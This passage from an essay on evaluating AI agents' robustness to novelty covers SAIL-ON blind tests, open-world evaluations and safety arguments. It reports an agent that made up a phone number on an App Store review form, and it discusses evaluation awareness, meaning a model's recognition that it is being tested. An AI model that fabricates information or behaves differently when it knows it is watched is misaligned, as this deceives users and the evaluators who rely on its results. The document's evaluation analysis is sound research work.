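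Kapoor and colleagues also discuss *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In their experiment, they told the agent it was under evaluation because they reasoned that success demonstrates a capability whether or not the agent knows it is being tested. That argument is sound for building software but weak for detecting novelty, because an agent that recognises a novelty trial has reason to expect a change and will probably need less evidence to report one than it would in ordinary use.

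### From games to the military scenario

SAIL-ON used the military scenario to test whether agents developed on games could cope with something closer to real operations. The scenario is also a simulation, because historical military data are too scarce or unreliable to train agents on. A good result there shows that an agent can move from one simulator to another, but it doesn't test the move to real aircraft.

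The scenario is also much simpler than the events that motivated it. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* opens with NATO's 1999 air campaign against Serbia. Serbian troops were better equipped and more steadfast than expected, and they adapted deliberately. Anti-aircraft fire forced NATO pilots to fly higher, which made targets harder to locate, and the Serbs used missiles with radar emission control. The weather was also bad. The simulated scenario has one jet, one target and two missile launchers, and the team found few meaningful examples for the top levels of the hierarchy. The team also left out changes that make the mission easier. It wanted novel events to stay "reasonable and realistic", which keeps the test relevant but excludes surprises that planners would have called unrealistic beforehand.

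An evaluator can use data to test whether scores in games predict scores in the military scenario. Holder and colleagues give no figures on this in their retrospective. With ten agents, the correlation between the two sets of scores would have to be above about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so even a fairly strong relationship could go undetected. An evaluator could get more data by scoring each agent separately on each type of novelty, then checking whether an agent that is weak on, say, new relations in games is also weak on them in the military scenario.

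### What blind tests did achieve

These objections apply to using the scores to certify robustness, which was not the programme's main use for them. Its blind tests were an alternative to self-chosen tests, which Holder and colleagues argue misrepresent an agent's abilities and often lead to systems that fail in use. They don't present their own method as complete, writing that "true open-world tasks are those we have not yet considered".

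There is some direct evidence that blind changes are a harder test. In Cao and colleagues' study, the programs included checks meant to detect failures. In Seaquest, these checks missed 39% of failures under nine changes the researchers wrote, and 59% under changes whose authors had seen neither the programs nor their results. The evidence is weak because the 95% interval for the second figure runs from 35% to 80%, but the difference is in the direction DARPA expected.

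Comparing methods also requires less from a test than certifying one does. If two agents face the same unusually easy novelties, both benefit, so the comparison is wrong only when the choice of novelties favours one agent over the other. A measured failure rate is too low whenever the tested novelties are easier than the ones that matter. Blind tests in several domains were a clear improvement on what came before for deciding which research approach deserves more work.

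In *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues (2024) distinguish weak, semi-strong and strong forms of open-world learning. They argue that a fully developed system should do more than recover. It should be *antifragile*, meaning that, like the immune system, it adapts quickly to adverse events and becomes better at handling them. SAIL-ON's scores can't show this because testers reset the agent after every trial, so even an NRP above 1 isn't evidence of antifragility.

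### Long real-world tasks as complementary evidence

Kapoor and colleagues propose a different kind of test, the *open-world evaluation*, in which an agent carries out one long task in a real setting. People may help with incidental obstacles, and researchers study the agent's logs closely instead of computing a single score. In the first experiment, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it published in Apple's App Store, at a cost of about $1,000. People intervened five times, but only once because of a shortcoming of the agent, which had lost track of where its credentials were.

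According to the logs, the agent asked for help when it couldn't find its credentials but later made up a phone number when Apple's review form required one. A novelty trial with a success score would have counted this run as a success. This matters for robustness because the agent responded honestly to one unexpected obstacle and dishonestly to the other.

Such a task has no scheduled onset of novelty, no baseline and usually no second run, so it can't measure detection delay or rank agents. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that success under favourable conditions doesn't demonstrate reliability. After one success in one attempt, the formula for perfect records gives an upper limit of 95% on the failure rate. The task is still useful because real settings produce obstacles that no generator's author thought of.

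Evaluators could therefore combine the two methods by collecting the surprises that agents meet in long real tasks and checking how many of them the novelty generator could have produced. If it could have produced all of 20 surprises, the 95% upper limit on the share it couldn't produce is 13.9%, provided the 20 are typical of the setting. If it couldn't have produced six of them, it is missing something important. The check covers only surprises that someone noticed in the logs, so it is better at exposing gaps than at ruling them out.

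### What a safety argument needs besides the scores

A *safety argument* explains why a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and gives evidence for each step. Novelty scores can support one step of it. A rough calculation shows where they belong:

- expected harm per year = changes per year × share not handled × harm when not handled

Trials estimate only the middle term. If an operator expects two significant changes a year and relies on the 15.3% limit, the agent may fail to handle up to 0.31 changes a year, or about one every three years. The operator needs records from the actual setting to estimate the number of changes and to show that they resemble the tested ones. Whether one failure every three years is acceptable depends entirely on the last term.

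Some changes can't be detected before they do harm, so the argument must also include limits on damage that don't depend on detection. In the fighter-jet scenario, a rule to send one aircraft and wait for the result before sending another would cap the loss from an undetected change at one aircraft per attempt. The rule's main advantage is that it doesn't require knowing what has changed.

In actual use, no tester announces the change, so something else must also trigger the response. When Cao and colleagues called agents back to failed programs without saying what had changed, Codex repaired 69 of 77 failures in Seaquest, all 37 in the web service and all 55 in AppWorld. The programs' own checks had missed all of these failures. In replayed deployments, even a perfect repairer recovered almost none of the lost value if it waited for those checks. A good score under given detection is therefore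 weak evidence of safety unless there is a reliable alarm. A simple alarm may be enough where the outcome is visible. In three domains, a rule that raised an alarm when successes fell below half their normal number missed 7% to 9% of failures. That rule wasn't available in AppWorld, because programs there couldn't observe whether their reports were correct.

The operator has to look for near misses as well as failures, because a performance score doesn't show when luck or someone else's caution prevented a failure. Dietterich gives the example of a self-driving car that must stay two metres away from pedestrians. If a pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps clear, the car records that it kept its distance, even though it would have broken the rule if the pedestrian hadn't reacted.

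Dietterich also calls for evidence that doesn't depend on a sample, such as a proof that a model's output changes smoothly with its input or that the model relies on no spurious correlations. A proof of smoothness would cover inputs that no test included, though a model whose output changes smoothly can still be wrong. For changes that neither tests nor proofs cover, he looks to organisations that handle dangerous technology reliably. They assume that their systems have failure modes nobody has seen, investigate anomalies as symptoms of them, and practise improvising repairs. An operator can adopt those habits by keeping the people, data and tools that produced the agent ready to revise it at short notice.
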